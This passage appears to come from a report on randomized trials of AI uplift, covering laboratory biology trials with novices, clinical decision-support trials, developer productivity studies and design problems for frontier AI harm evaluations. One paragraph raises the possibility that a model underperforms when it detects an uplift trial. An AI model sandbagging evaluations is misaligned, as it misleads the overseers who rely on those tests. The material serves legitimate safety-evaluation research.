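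Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author on the trial, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but notes in METR's account that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. A crossover trial, in which each expert works both with and without the model, would allow for these differences, but experts who had the model first could carry what they learned into the task without it.

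Trials with novices and trials with experts answer different questions, and people with intermediate training may be more neglected than either group. A biology graduate who has never worked with viruses is easier to recruit than a virologist and has more to gain from a model than someone who can't judge its answers.

### Newer models

Developers have mostly tested people on written plans. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards it had removed.

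Anthropic's later assessments are more worrying than the laboratory trial. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company is somewhat uncertain about this, and it gives the public only Fable, the version with stronger safeguards.

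*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the next version, Mythos 5.2. Each of two scenarios had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

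These time savings are estimates, because there were no teams working without the model to compare against. METR's software developers misjudged even whether AI had sped them up, so experts' impressions of what they could have done alone are weak evidence. The graders may be more detached, but they also had to estimate how the teams would have done without the model.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, though Active Site plans to run more trials, and Righetti would like one about every six months. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, a repeat of the same size will be too small to distinguish the effect from chance. It would be likely to detect an effect only if novices with current models were about three times as likely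 to succeed as those with only the internet.

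## What stands between accurate advice and a changed outcome

In the laboratory trial, a novice needed a workable plan from the language model and then enough skill to carry it out. Several things also have to happen before advice changes an outcome in a clinic or a software company, and an offline accuracy test measures only one of them.

### Six steps and their product

AI advice improves an outcome only if it is right, differs from what the user would have done anyway, reaches the user in time and persuades the user to act. The action also has to be possible, which it isn't if the clinic has run out of the drug, and it has to make a difference to the result. The share of cases with a better outcome is then

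right × new × seen × followed × possible × effective

With invented numbers, this could be 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.019. A tool that is right 90% of the time would improve the outcome in about 2% of cases. Making it right every time would raise that to only 2.2%. If accuracy stayed at 90% but users followed 80% of the advice instead of half, the figure would be 3.1%.

Wrong advice does harm through the same steps. Suppose that in the 10% of cases where the tool is wrong, the user would have been right 80% of the time without it and follows the advice a fifth of the time. With the other shares unchanged, the tool worsens the outcome in 0.35% of cases, and the net benefit falls to about 1.6%.

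The 0.9 may itself be too high if it comes from exam questions. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning, but some models' accuracy fell by more than a third.

### Where the shares depend on each other

Multiplying the shares gives an exact result if researchers measure each share only among the cases that passed the earlier steps. They can rarely do this, and multiplying shares from separate studies means treating the steps as independent.

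Tools tend to be right in easy cases, which users also get right. Suppose users are right in 80% of cases and the tool in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the tool is right in 18% of cases. But if the tool is right in 98% of the cases that users get right and 58% of those they get wrong, its accuracy is still 90%, and the share of cases where only the tool is right falls to under 12%.

People also find it easier to follow advice they already agree with. In the later trial of specialists' recommendations for kidney patients, clinicians carried out 34% of the recommendations, but they took 24% of the same steps under usual care, so the advice added only about 10 percentage points. A tool that flags more true cases usually flags more false ones too, and the false alarms may lead users to stop reading its advice.

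Ideally, users would follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 82.6% of questions correctly with a language model and 70.8% without one. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched 77% of the time if the model's answer had a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it didn't. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, a citation cut the share who resisted from 92% to 35%.

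A citation made people 43 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 57 points more likely to follow wrong advice. By these figures, citations help only if the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. The citations weren't randomized, so the questions with good citations may have differed in other ways.

### Ten trials side by side

The last column of the table gives the step at which each tool's effect seems to have stopped.

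| Trial | Assigned by chance | Compared with | Use of the tool | Process result | Final result | Lost or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics | 103 clinical officers | Same record system without the tool | Officers followed 77% of reviewed red alerts at least partly | Better notes, no clear change in specific decisions | Treatment failure: odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Unclear |
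| TRICORDER | 205 general practices | Usual care | Examinations of under 2% of patients | Heart failure diagnoses: rate ratio 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | No shift away from diagnosis in hospital | Lost at "seen" |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | 77 hospitals | Usual care | Two weeks of intensive use before enrolment | Care score 91.4% against 89.8% | Vascular events: hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) | Kept, size uncertain |
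| CONCERN | 74 hospital units | Usual care | Automatic score every hour | More transfers to intensive care | Risk of death 35.6% lower | Kept, size uncertain |
| Penn cancer clinics | 8 clinic groups, stepped wedge | Weekly emails without predictions | Text messages by default | Conversations: odds ratio 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72) | Cancer drugs near death: odds ratio 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57), from few cases | Kept at "followed", then unclear |
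| SCREEN | 45 wards in 9 groups, stepped wedge | Hidden alerts | Alerts for about 15% of patients | Early fluids for 14.4% of flagged patients against 6.8% | Deaths: risk ratio 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) after adjustment | Kept at "followed", then unclear |
| HELP | 134 wards, stepped wedge | No tool | 19 of 40 surveyed doctors had tried it | Little change in vancomycin use | Deaths 3 points lower (90% interval: 6 lower to no difference) | Lost at "seen" |
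| Yale kidney alert | 6,030 patients | Hidden alerts | Pop-up on opening the chart | Fluids for 38.4% against 34.8% | Death, dialysis or worse injury: risk ratio 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) | Lost at "new" or "followed" |
| METR, early 2025 | 246 programming tasks | No AI | AI in about 84% of tasks that allowed it | Developers accepted under 44% of suggestions | 19% more time (2% to 39%) | Lost at "right" |
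| Laboratory novices | 153 people | Internet only | Eight weeks' access to several models | Ahead at 21 of 22 steps | All core tasks: 5.2% against 6.6% | Unclear |

TRICORDER and HELP depended on someone picking up a device or opening a program, and few people did. Clinicians often learned nothing new from the Yale alert, since they recorded most of the diagnoses without it, and following it more closely might not have helped either. The Nanjing alert changed treatment much more without clearly improving kidney function, which suggests that the obstacle there was between changing treatment and improving the outcome.

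The Kenyan data can't show whether the effect of the advice reached patients or, if it didn't, where it stopped. Most of the advice that Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed was sound, and officers acted on much of it. But the advice may have improved the notes more than the treatment, or it may have prevented too few treatment failures for the trial to detect.

In METR's trial, developers spent time reading and rejecting bad AI suggestions. That time isn't visible in the finished work, but it means a tool can slow people down even if they never act on its mistakes.

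### Members of the public with a chatbot

Experiments with written cases can isolate the steps between advice and outcome better than field trials because researchers know the right answer and can read every conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Participants read medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain them and chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

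The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, in conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. About 28% of the right answers were therefore lost during the conversations, and at least half of the rest between the conversation and the final answer.

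Participants often left out facts the chatbot needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots' replies could also depend heavily on wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

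Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were right, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The comparison group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than chatbot users. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a response, but the chatbots alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so always following their advice would have brought a limited gain. Participants were paid £2.25 and weren't ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully.

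Tests without human participants wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, 60.7% of its answers named a relevant condition, but its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. The chatbots' results on medical exam questions about the same conditions also predicted little about how people would do.

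### Doctors with GPT-4 on written cases

Even doctors, who know which facts matter, can score lower when using a model than the model scores alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

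In the GPT-4 arm, all 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the model, so the benefit must have been lost in what they asked or how they used the answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial didn't test the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts and doctors' attachment to their first diagnosis.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group found a different result for decisions about tests and treatment. In this trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

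We can compare the trials by how much of the model's advantage the doctors captured:

captured share = (doctors with model − doctors without) / (model alone − doctors without)

The adjusted differences give a ratio of 2/16, or about an eighth, in the first trial and 6.5/7.3, or about 90%, in the second. Both ratios are imprecise, but doctors had access to GPT-4 in both trials, so the model's knowledge can't easily explain such a gap. The difference in tasks might explain it. To accept a new diagnosis, a doctor has to give up the old one, whereas a doctor can add the model's suggestions to a treatment plan and keep their own. The second trial's scoring also gave credit for right items without penalizing wrong ones, which rewards longer lists.

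The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suspect that using the model gave the doctors a useful pause to think, and they propose adding a group that pauses to consider alternatives without a model. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the difference between the groups fell to 3.7 points, but using the model affected answer length, so the adjusted comparison could be biased despite the randomization.

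Researchers can also isolate the "followed" step by keeping the model the same and varying how it presents its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with GPT-4's help, and the format of its explanations affected how often the doctors were right.

Language models improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy slightly, on average across studies. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). That would move an average doctor to about the 58th percentile of doctors working without a model.

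In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI from 420 papers in any field. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. People gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. They checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

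### When accuracy understates the effect

A tool can also do more good than you would expect from its accuracy, because users can learn from it and apply what they learn elsewhere. The six-step product leaves out this benefit, since it counts only the cases in which a user follows correct advice. Over time, the Kenyan clinicians triggered fewer red alerts on the first check, and the customer support agents stayed faster when their software was down.

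Advice can also help by prompting someone to act, as when an alert about a baby's fast heart rate led a clinical officer in Nairobi to find a heart defect. About two-thirds of the patients Penn's model rated at high risk of dying were still alive at the end of follow-up, but a conversation about goals can help them too. The Yale alert was right far more often but had no clear overall benefit, so ranking the Penn and Yale tools by offline accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

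A tool that is no better than the average user can still help by making care more uniform, if the weakest users follow it and the strongest ignore it. The support agents fit this pattern, because the least skilled gained most. Vascular events may also have fallen so much in GOLDEN BRIDGE II partly because care became more consistent in ways the score didn't capture.

Users and tools can also correct each other. If each is right in 60% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one is right in 84%, so a user who always recognized the right answer would do better than either alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with a model did better than either students or the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' average suggests that such a result is unusual.

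### Small samples and old models

Some null results may come from trials that were too small. This is a good explanation for the Kenyan and laboratory trials. It doesn't explain TRICORDER, whose confidence interval excludes all but a very small increase in diagnoses, or Bean and colleagues' study, in which the chatbot groups did significantly worse at naming conditions.

Goh and colleagues' first trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but the doctors in it also failed to use much of what GPT-4 could offer. They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, assuming a standard deviation of 16.2. With that standard deviation, the average effect in Tretow and colleagues' meta-analysis would be about 3 points. An effect of that size is well within the trial's confidence interval, and detecting it would have taken about 300 doctors instead of 50. However, the trial did rule out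 a gain of more than 8 points, which is only half of GPT-4's estimated advantage over the doctors.

Newer models seem to help more in some settings. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those given the model diagnosed 57.5% of difficult cases correctly, compared with 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone got 77.1%, so access to it closed about half the gap between unaided participants and the model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. METR's second trial also suggests that newer tools produce better results.

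Better models haven't closed the gap between what AI can do alone and what people do with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older, non-generative AI. People working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The group's new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably out of date too.

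The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge would probably have helped little. A newer model would have to be better at asking questions and making its best answer stand out. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will improve results with real users. Chatbots can also still misjudge when a patient needs care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies.

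The age of the models also can't explain the results for tools that few people used or that told doctors what they already knew. Future trials may even find smaller differences with better models, because people in the control arm will have them too. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for American clinicians, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Unless researchers blocked such tools, usual care in a new American trial would probably include them, and the trial would measure what a second AI tool adds to the first.

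## What studies of frontier AI uplift and harm can take from these trials

Control groups that already use AI are also a problem in studies of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven dealt with worst-case misuse, and the interviewees didn't expect three of the studies to be made public.

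Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties and rate how specific each is to language models. The only wholly new one is that a developer can change the model during a study without telling the researchers. Four others also arise in ordinary trials, but the usual remedies work less well in trials of language models. These are contamination, the choice of control group, the lack of blinding, and differences in people's skill with AI.

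*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Ayoola et al., 2026) proposes 33 guidelines, most adapted from medicine and the social sciences. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plan, report the intention-to-treat analysis first, fix the model's version and look for harms such as lost skills. Ayoola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

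These trials also offer a template for claims that includes the population, the AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period. In that form, the laboratory trial's main result is that eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models changed the share of novices who completed all the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (about −9 to +6), compared with the internet alone. The broader claim that AI doesn't help people make viruses leaves out most of these details.

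In one guideline, Ayoola and colleagues call for new claims about AI's effects to have a P value below 0.005, instead of the 0.05 usual in medicine. METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, with a P value of about 0.03, would then count only as suggestive. The stricter standard requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect.

Lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5% seems sensible for claims of benefit but risky for claims of harm, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given harm at the 5% level has only a 50% chance at the 0.5% level. Studies of frontier AI could instead require less evidence of harm than of benefit, as the Yale kidney trial's stopping guidelines did.

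### Participants who talk to each other

People in the control group of an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas those in the control group of a drug trial can rarely get the drug, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. To limit this, researchers can hand out restricted laptops and block websites. Some interviewees also suggested letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI.

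The interviewees would then exclude data from people who broke the rules. This would undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because control participants who cheat may be the most determined ones. It seems better to keep them in the main analysis and use their answers to estimate the contamination.

Ayoola and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups where participants are likely to share what they learn. A typical uplift study is hardly large enough for this. If its 110 participants came from 11 classes of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, they would provide only as much information as 76 people assigned individually. Keeping participants apart requires a smaller sample, and it suits a study of someone who works alone. To study a threat from organized groups, researchers would have to assign whole teams, since sharing is part of what makes a team dangerous.

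### Comparing a new model with an old one

When everyone already has AI, researchers can compare two models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes an uplift trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. The researchers concealed the models' names, which isn't possible when one group has no AI. Most participants scored zero, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. If everyone with Kimi K3 had scored zero, at least five of the ten people with Beam would have needed to score above zero for the difference to be significant in a two-sided test.

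Comparing a new model with the previous one shows how much the new release adds to the existing risk, but it can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raises people's success rate by a tenth, no single step looks alarming, yet the rate ends up 2.6 times as high. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they test each new drug against the last one and accept a slightly worse result every time. Researchers could measure the total change by adding a third group without AI, for as long as they can find people willing to join it.

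### Encouragement when access can't be withheld

If a system is already public, researchers can randomize encouragement to use it, such as training, reminders or a free subscription. They can then estimate the effect on people whose use changed because of the encouragement. The AI stethoscope and GitHub Copilot trials used the same method.

A trial that encourages people to use an AI system, rather than controlling their access, needs many participants. Suppose 40% of people use the system anyway and 65% use it with encouragement. The encouragement changes the behaviour of only a quarter of the group, so the difference in outcomes is a quarter of the effect on those people, and the trial needs 16 times as many participants as one that could switch access on and off. The encouragement must also have no effect on outcomes except through use of the system. A training session that includes advice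 about online fraud, for example, could prevent harm by itself.

Trials that encourage a random group to use a system cannot measure harm to the keenest users, who use it in both groups and may be most at risk. Researchers could instead pay a random half of regular users to stop for a month, which is also easier to justify than promoting a system that might be harmful. But METR found that many developers refuse to work without AI even for pay. The trial would also measure the effect of losing the system, which may differ from the effect of never having had it if users have lost skills while using it.

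### Models that change or arrive during a trial

One interviewee described a cybersecurity study in which the model began to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants with AI at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If it reaches some participants before others, they aren't all using the same version. Developers could prevent both problems by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of the study.

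A fixed model version also becomes outdated as newer models are released. Luca Righetti writes for METR that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. He mentions the idea of a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people as new models appeared. Medicine has a similar design, the platform trial, in which researchers add new treatments to a running trial and compare them with a shared control group. A British trial of this kind tested a series of treatments for COVID-19.

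Testing several models against one shared control group takes fewer participants than running separate trials. Four separate trials, each with 50 people using a model and 50 without AI, need 400 people. A single trial with 75 controls and 38 people per model gives the same precision with 227 people. The reduction is smaller if the models join at different times, because analysts should compare each model only with controls from the same months. Otherwise a change over time, such as participants getting better at finding instructions online, could look like an effect of the newer model.

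Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it is in a trial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift trial, and raises this as a possible reason for a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hiding participants' group assignments from them doesn't solve this problem, but researchers can make the trial look more like normal use.

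### Outcomes between a test score and a catastrophe

Trials can measure everyday harms as final outcomes. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomized access to an AI tutor among 2,379 students at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities. Testing the tutor's answers wouldn't have revealed either effect. Across all courses, the estimated loss in grades was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence (P < 0.10).

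Studies of catastrophic harm can't measure the catastrophe itself, so they have to measure a substitute outcome. Medical researchers use blood pressure as a substitute for strokes because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents them. But a substitute that seems reasonable can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in order to prevent deaths, until a randomized trial found that the drugs increased them. Researchers can't test whether success at a laboratory task predicts biological attacks in this way, so the task's relevance has to rest on expert judgement about what an attack would require.

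Researchers can at least measure several stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate results for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, hands-on work and recovery from failure. Small gains at each step can produce a large overall gain. If a project has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, and AI raises each chance to 30%, the chance of completing all five rises 7.6-fold, as long as success at one step is unrelated to success at another. In practice, capable people tend to succeed at every step, as in the laboratory trial, so the true ratio would probably be lower. A single step that AI can't help with would also keep overall success low.

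Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting participants attempt every stage, even if they failed the one before. This would provide many more observations of the late stages, which few people reached in the larger laboratory trial. But this design still covers only one route to the goal, and as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others.

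### A staged release in random order

Developers often release a system in stages because they can't serve everyone at once. Another interviewee considers these rollouts an underused opportunity for research, since they happen anyway and cost little extra to study. If the developer stages access by country or price plan, the groups may differ in other ways that affect the comparison. If the developer instead randomizes the order in which groups get access, the release becomes a stepped-wedge trial.

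Suppose a developer plans to give a system to 60 organizations with 200 users each, and half of the organizations have it at a given time. Without the system, 2% of users suffer a recorded harm in a month, such as a break-in to their account, and the intraclass correlation is 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about 3, so the 6,000 users in each half count as about 2,000 independent users. By the sample size formula from the Kenyan trial, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reached about 3.4%, or roughly 85 more harmed users in that month.

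The table shows how other choices would change this.

| Design | Smallest rise from 2% that the trial would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 60 organizations of 200 users | to 3.4% |
| The same, with P below 0.005 as the standard | to 4.0% |
| 60 organizations of 400 users | to 3.3% |
| 60 organizations with unlimited users | to 3.1% |
| 120 organizations of 200 users | to 3.0% |
| 12,000 users assigned individually | to 2.8% |

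Even a developer with millions of users therefore needs many organizations if it assigns access by organization. Assigning access by individual user is more efficient, but it works only if colleagues don't share accounts or results and the harm falls on the user. When someone uses the system to write a fraudulent email, the victim may work at an organization without it. The trial would then count the harm in the control group and understate the system's effect.

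Releasing the system in waves limits the harm it can do. With six waves of ten organizations, a month apart, only 2,000 users have the system in the first month. Comparing them with the 10,000 who don't yet have it would reliably detect a rise in harm to about 4.3%, so if harm more than doubled, the release could be stopped before most users were exposed.

Waves also let analysts compare each organization with its own past. If they had several months of earlier records and the differences between organizations were perfectly stable, the smallest rise they could detect would approach the 2.8% of an individually randomized trial.

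Stepped-wedge trials are sensitive to time trends. Suppose the monthly rate of harm climbs steadily from 2.0% before the first wave to 3.2% after the last because criminals everywhere become more active. A pooled comparison would show 2.9% with the system and 2.3% without it, even if the system did nothing. Adjusting for the month corrects this, but the standard stepped-wedge model can still understate a harm that grows as users and attackers discover what the system can do.

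If a type of harm takes three months to become apparent and the waves are a month apart, half of the organizations will have the system before anyone notices a problem in the first ten. A longer gap between waves would make the trial safer and more informative, but it would delay revenue, so a developer has a reason to keep it short.

### Who decides that a harm is acceptable

To show that a release hasn't raised harm too much, a developer would need to set a non-inferiority margin, as in the HELP trial. In the example, ruling out a rise of more than one percentage point would take about 92 organizations. The developer would have to state in advance that a rise from 2% to 3% is tolerable, and few companies would want to put that in writing. But a company that releases a system after a smaller trial accepts at least that much uncertainty.

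Ayoola and colleagues want researchers to set thresholds in advance for pausing a study, and to treat a difference in dropout between groups as a possible sign of harm. They don't settle who should apply such thresholds in a commercial release, where the developer usually holds the data, controls the system and loses money from a delay. An independent board like the one in the Yale trial could review each wave, with the power to stop the next. It should also review each type of organization separately, which the Yale board didn't do.

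### Trials twice a year, with written tests in between

Righetti points out that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a team of four needed more than a year to set up and run the laboratory trial. He proposes a separate programme of large trials, perhaps two a year. Developers would keep giving each new model quick written tests, and the trials would check whether those tests still predict much about what people can do with a model.

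The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with the estimated costs of two sets of biology test questions, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model costs little.

A trial of one model gives only one comparison between a test score and real performance, so at two trials a year a pattern would take years to appear. Testing a weak, a medium and a strong model in the same trial would show sooner whether people succeed more often in the laboratory when they use models with higher scores. The estimates would also need to be more precise than those of the 2025 trial, whose confidence interval was so wide that almost any written test would be consistent with it.

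Righetti also recommends registering forecasts, as the laboratory trial's team did. A forecast makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. Developers could also register what they would do after each possible result. Righetti wants them to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, since filters for dangerous requests can take months to develop.

### Describing, testing or setting a threshold

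Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, reject testing uplift for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much, that success is too hard to measure, and that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. They propose that researchers instead record how people use the AI and which mistakes they make at each stage, giving observers' notes as much weight as success rates. Large studies could then supply realistic problems for automated tests of later models.

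Describing what participants did clearly adds to measuring their success, since Rodriguez and colleagues found unworkable plans in the laboratory trial's records that its success rates alone didn't reveal. But they had 77 people with models to study, and they knew from the randomized comparison that the models gave little overall benefit. Notes on people who use AI can't show how those people would have done without it.

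Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb for sample size has a similar gap. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest giving the AI to about 100 people, as enough to notice a success that happens 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 63%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Even then, researchers need a control group to know whether the AI was responsible.

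Differences between people don't rule out testing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that randomizing about 100 experts would probably be enough even if their abilities varied widely. Randomization would make the comparison fair, but with 50 experts per group, a trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, and each standard deviation is larger when abilities vary widely.

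Developers' safety policies need yes-or-no answers because they tie a model's release to thresholds. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set out a way to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, a second had only the internet, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

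Uplift counted as material if at least one rating rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this standard. Yet for all four types of weapon, experts judged 19% to 69% of the model's instruction to be at expert level. So expert-level answers didn't always improve people's plans much more than the internet did. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test.

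Fixing the criteria in advance makes a result harder to explain away, but half of this rule is too easy to meet. It compares original plans with those revised on the second day. Nobody revised a plan that day without the model, so the comparison mixes the model's help with the benefit of another day's work.

The other half of the rule, statistical significance, may be too hard to meet. For each type of weapon, about 45 people planned with the model from the start and about 90 began without it. Suppose a rating runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the analysis corrects for 30 comparisons. A true rise of 10 points, the amount Gupta and colleagues consider material, would be significant on any one rating only about a third of the time. A smaller study would be even less likely to find material uplift, so a developer could pass by recruiting fewer people. A rule meant to show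 that a model is safe should require the whole confidence interval to lie below the threshold, as in a non-inferiority trial.

### Malicious users, rare harms and releases that can't be undone

Researchers can't enrol people who want to commit mass murder, so they study students, professionals or experts instead. These stand-ins may give up sooner than a real attacker, but they also don't have to hide what they are doing, so it isn't clear in which direction the results err. Trials are also unlikely to include well-funded groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says these groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they can already do more, but that even a small gain could matter more in absolute terms if they have specialists and equipment.

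The worst harms are also too rare for staged releases to measure. If none of 6,000 users caused a disaster, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 users cause one. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million users with no disasters, and a system with 100 million users could still have up to 100. Staged releases can measure common harms such as fraud or lost skills, but evidence about catastrophes has to come from substitute tasks and reasoning about threats.

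A company can usually restrict a model that runs on its own computers, much as a regulator can withdraw a drug. Righetti's proposal of twice-yearly trials depends on that ability, because a dangerous model might be in use for months before the next result. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Any trial meant to inform the decision to publish therefore has to finish before the release, and a staged release can't limit the damage once the first group has the weights.

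Patients who consent to a drug trial bear most of the risk themselves, but a misused AI system can harm people who never agreed to take part. Randomizing the order of a release that would happen anyway exposes nobody to additional risk, so it is much easier to defend than releasing a system to find out whether it causes harm.

Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Medical trial reports should describe a treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, but a biosecurity study may have to leave those details out. Companies also keep commercial secrets. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving fuller reports to a smaller group of vetted readers. This allows some outside scrutiny, though everyone else has to trust those readers. In most cases, researchers could safely publish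 the length of the task and the number of participants.

### What a result from an old model says about a stronger one

A trial that finds no uplift from an old model doesn't show that a stronger one would provide none, because the stronger model may not make the same mistakes. A finding that an old model helped with harmful tasks stays relevant longer, because a more capable model can probably help at least as much unless its developer has added safeguards.

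People's skill at using AI changes over time, as the models do. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another pointed out that safety decisions often depend on how well people will use a model in a few years, whereas a trial measures how well they use it now. Researchers could better approximate this future use by giving some participants weeks of training with the model before the trial.

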